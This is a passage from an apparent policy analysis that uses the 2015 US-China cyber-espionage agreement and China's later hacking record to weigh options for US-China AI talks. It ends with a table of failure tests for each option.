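The 2013 figure comes from Segal and Laskai, the autumn 2015 figure from Lawfare, and the others from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, which describes them as new attacks. The Dark Reading figures must include break-ins that had started earlier, because at 60 new ones a month FireEye would have reached its total of 262 in less than five months. Part of the fall may therefore have come from victims finding and removing intruders more quickly.

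Nearly half of the fall in Chinese economic cyber-espionage after April 2014 came before July 2015. The steepest part came that summer, in the run-up to the agreement, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Security executives and government advisers said at the time that China appeared to be keeping its promise, but the decline had begun more than a year before Xi made that promise.

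Explanations for the decline in Chinese economic cyber espionage differ. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, credited the embarrassment of his company's 2013 accusations and the charges against the officers, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reforms, which brought the army's hackers under central control and cracked down on officials who used state resources for themselves. Lawfare suggested that the American accusations had helped Xi do this. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may instead have moved the work from army hackers, who were fairly easy to detect, to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, so that Americans noticed less theft. The army reforms fit the slow decline from mid-2014, and the threat of sanctions fits the sharp drop in the summer of 2015. The agreement itself probably added little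 beyond giving Beijing a dignified way to accept an American demand.

Some hacking continued, but it was hard to tell whether it broke the promise. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. In the spring of 2016, three groups broke into the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, but FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. Armies and car makers both use such software, so Beijing could have described even a proven theft as ordinary spying.

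American officials later concluded that the theft had resumed. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble for commercial gain, though they did not accuse the Chinese state. A year later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, the South China Morning Post reported. He also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015.

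In December 2018 the United States charged hackers from the group APT10 over attacks on companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The hackers had reached clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment, according to the Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*. Britain said it also broke promises China had made to Britain and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

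Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return. Beijing may never have meant to stop, only to avoid getting caught. Or it may have decided it had little to gain from the agreement once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies. The second explanation is more useful to a negotiator, since it implies China kept the promise while it was getting something in return. Either way, the promise worked best when outsiders could detect violations, Washington had a penalty ready and Xi had reasons of his own to comply. A secret AI project would be much harder to detect than a break-in at a customer's network.

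China's record on other promises is just as mixed. At the same press conference in 2015, Xi said China did "not intend" to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but by 2018 American officials were reporting missiles there. In 2019 China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control, as Xi had promised Trump. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply, but Chinese suppliers turned to selling the ingredients to Mexican traffickers. Beijing has complaints too. In 1982 Washington said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but it has since sold the island far more. American officials reply that the reduction depended on China's peaceful conduct. Both governments have treated a stated intention as less than a promise, which is a good reason to look for firmer wording in any agreement on AI.

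### Three intermediate policies

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, recommend talks without concessions, following Matt Sheehan's "parallel" approach. Neither side could cheat, since neither would have promised anything. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and China's support for open models would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander take the Lima statement as their example. They argue that each government already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, so negotiators only had to settle when and how to say so.

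Singer proposes a technical exchange with limits on what the two sides share. They could discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They would not reveal the prompts they use to draw sensitive data out of a model, or the specialist knowledge of biology that developers put into some models. American officials would ask the AI companies what was safe to share, while remembering that the companies have their own interests. These limits will be hard to keep, because engineers learn most about a test from examples of what worked.

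Talks tied to conduct would follow the pattern of 2015, when Washington threatened sanctions before Beijing promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Segal and Laskai later recommended joint accusations with allies and sanctions on the companies that profited from theft. For AI, Washington might offer a deeper technical exchange if the Chinese developers it accuses of copying stopped using false accounts, and withdraw the offer if they started again. McGuire, by contrast, would tighten the controls whatever China did, so Beijing would gain nothing by behaving better. The incident channel should be exempt from these conditions, because if Washington cut it off to punish a theft, neither side would get a warning of the next accident.

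The failure tests in the table are suggestions, for use in December 2028. They include McGuire's policy for comparison.

| Policy | What would show that it had failed |
|---|---|
| Talks without concessions | The two sides have met fewer than four times, or spent the sessions on export controls, or neither can name a test or safeguard that it changed after hearing from the other |
| Technical exchange with limits | One side has used a disclosed method to build a stronger model or attack the other's, or the delegates have exchanged only what was already public |
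| Talks tied to conduct | Copying drops before each meeting and returns afterwards, or Washington punishes China despite better conduct, or lets worse conduct pass |
| Narrow talks with maximum pressure | The American lead is still eight months or less, or it has grown and China is no readier to bargain |

The tests for copying and for the American lead will work only if somebody records the starting point now. FireEye had kept records since early 2013, so in 2016 it could show that the hacking had begun to fall before the agreement. Without those records, people would probably have credited the agreement with the whole decline. Anthropic's counts of messages from suspicious accounts could provide a similar baseline for copying. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, as FireEye did, so a second developer should publish its own figures.
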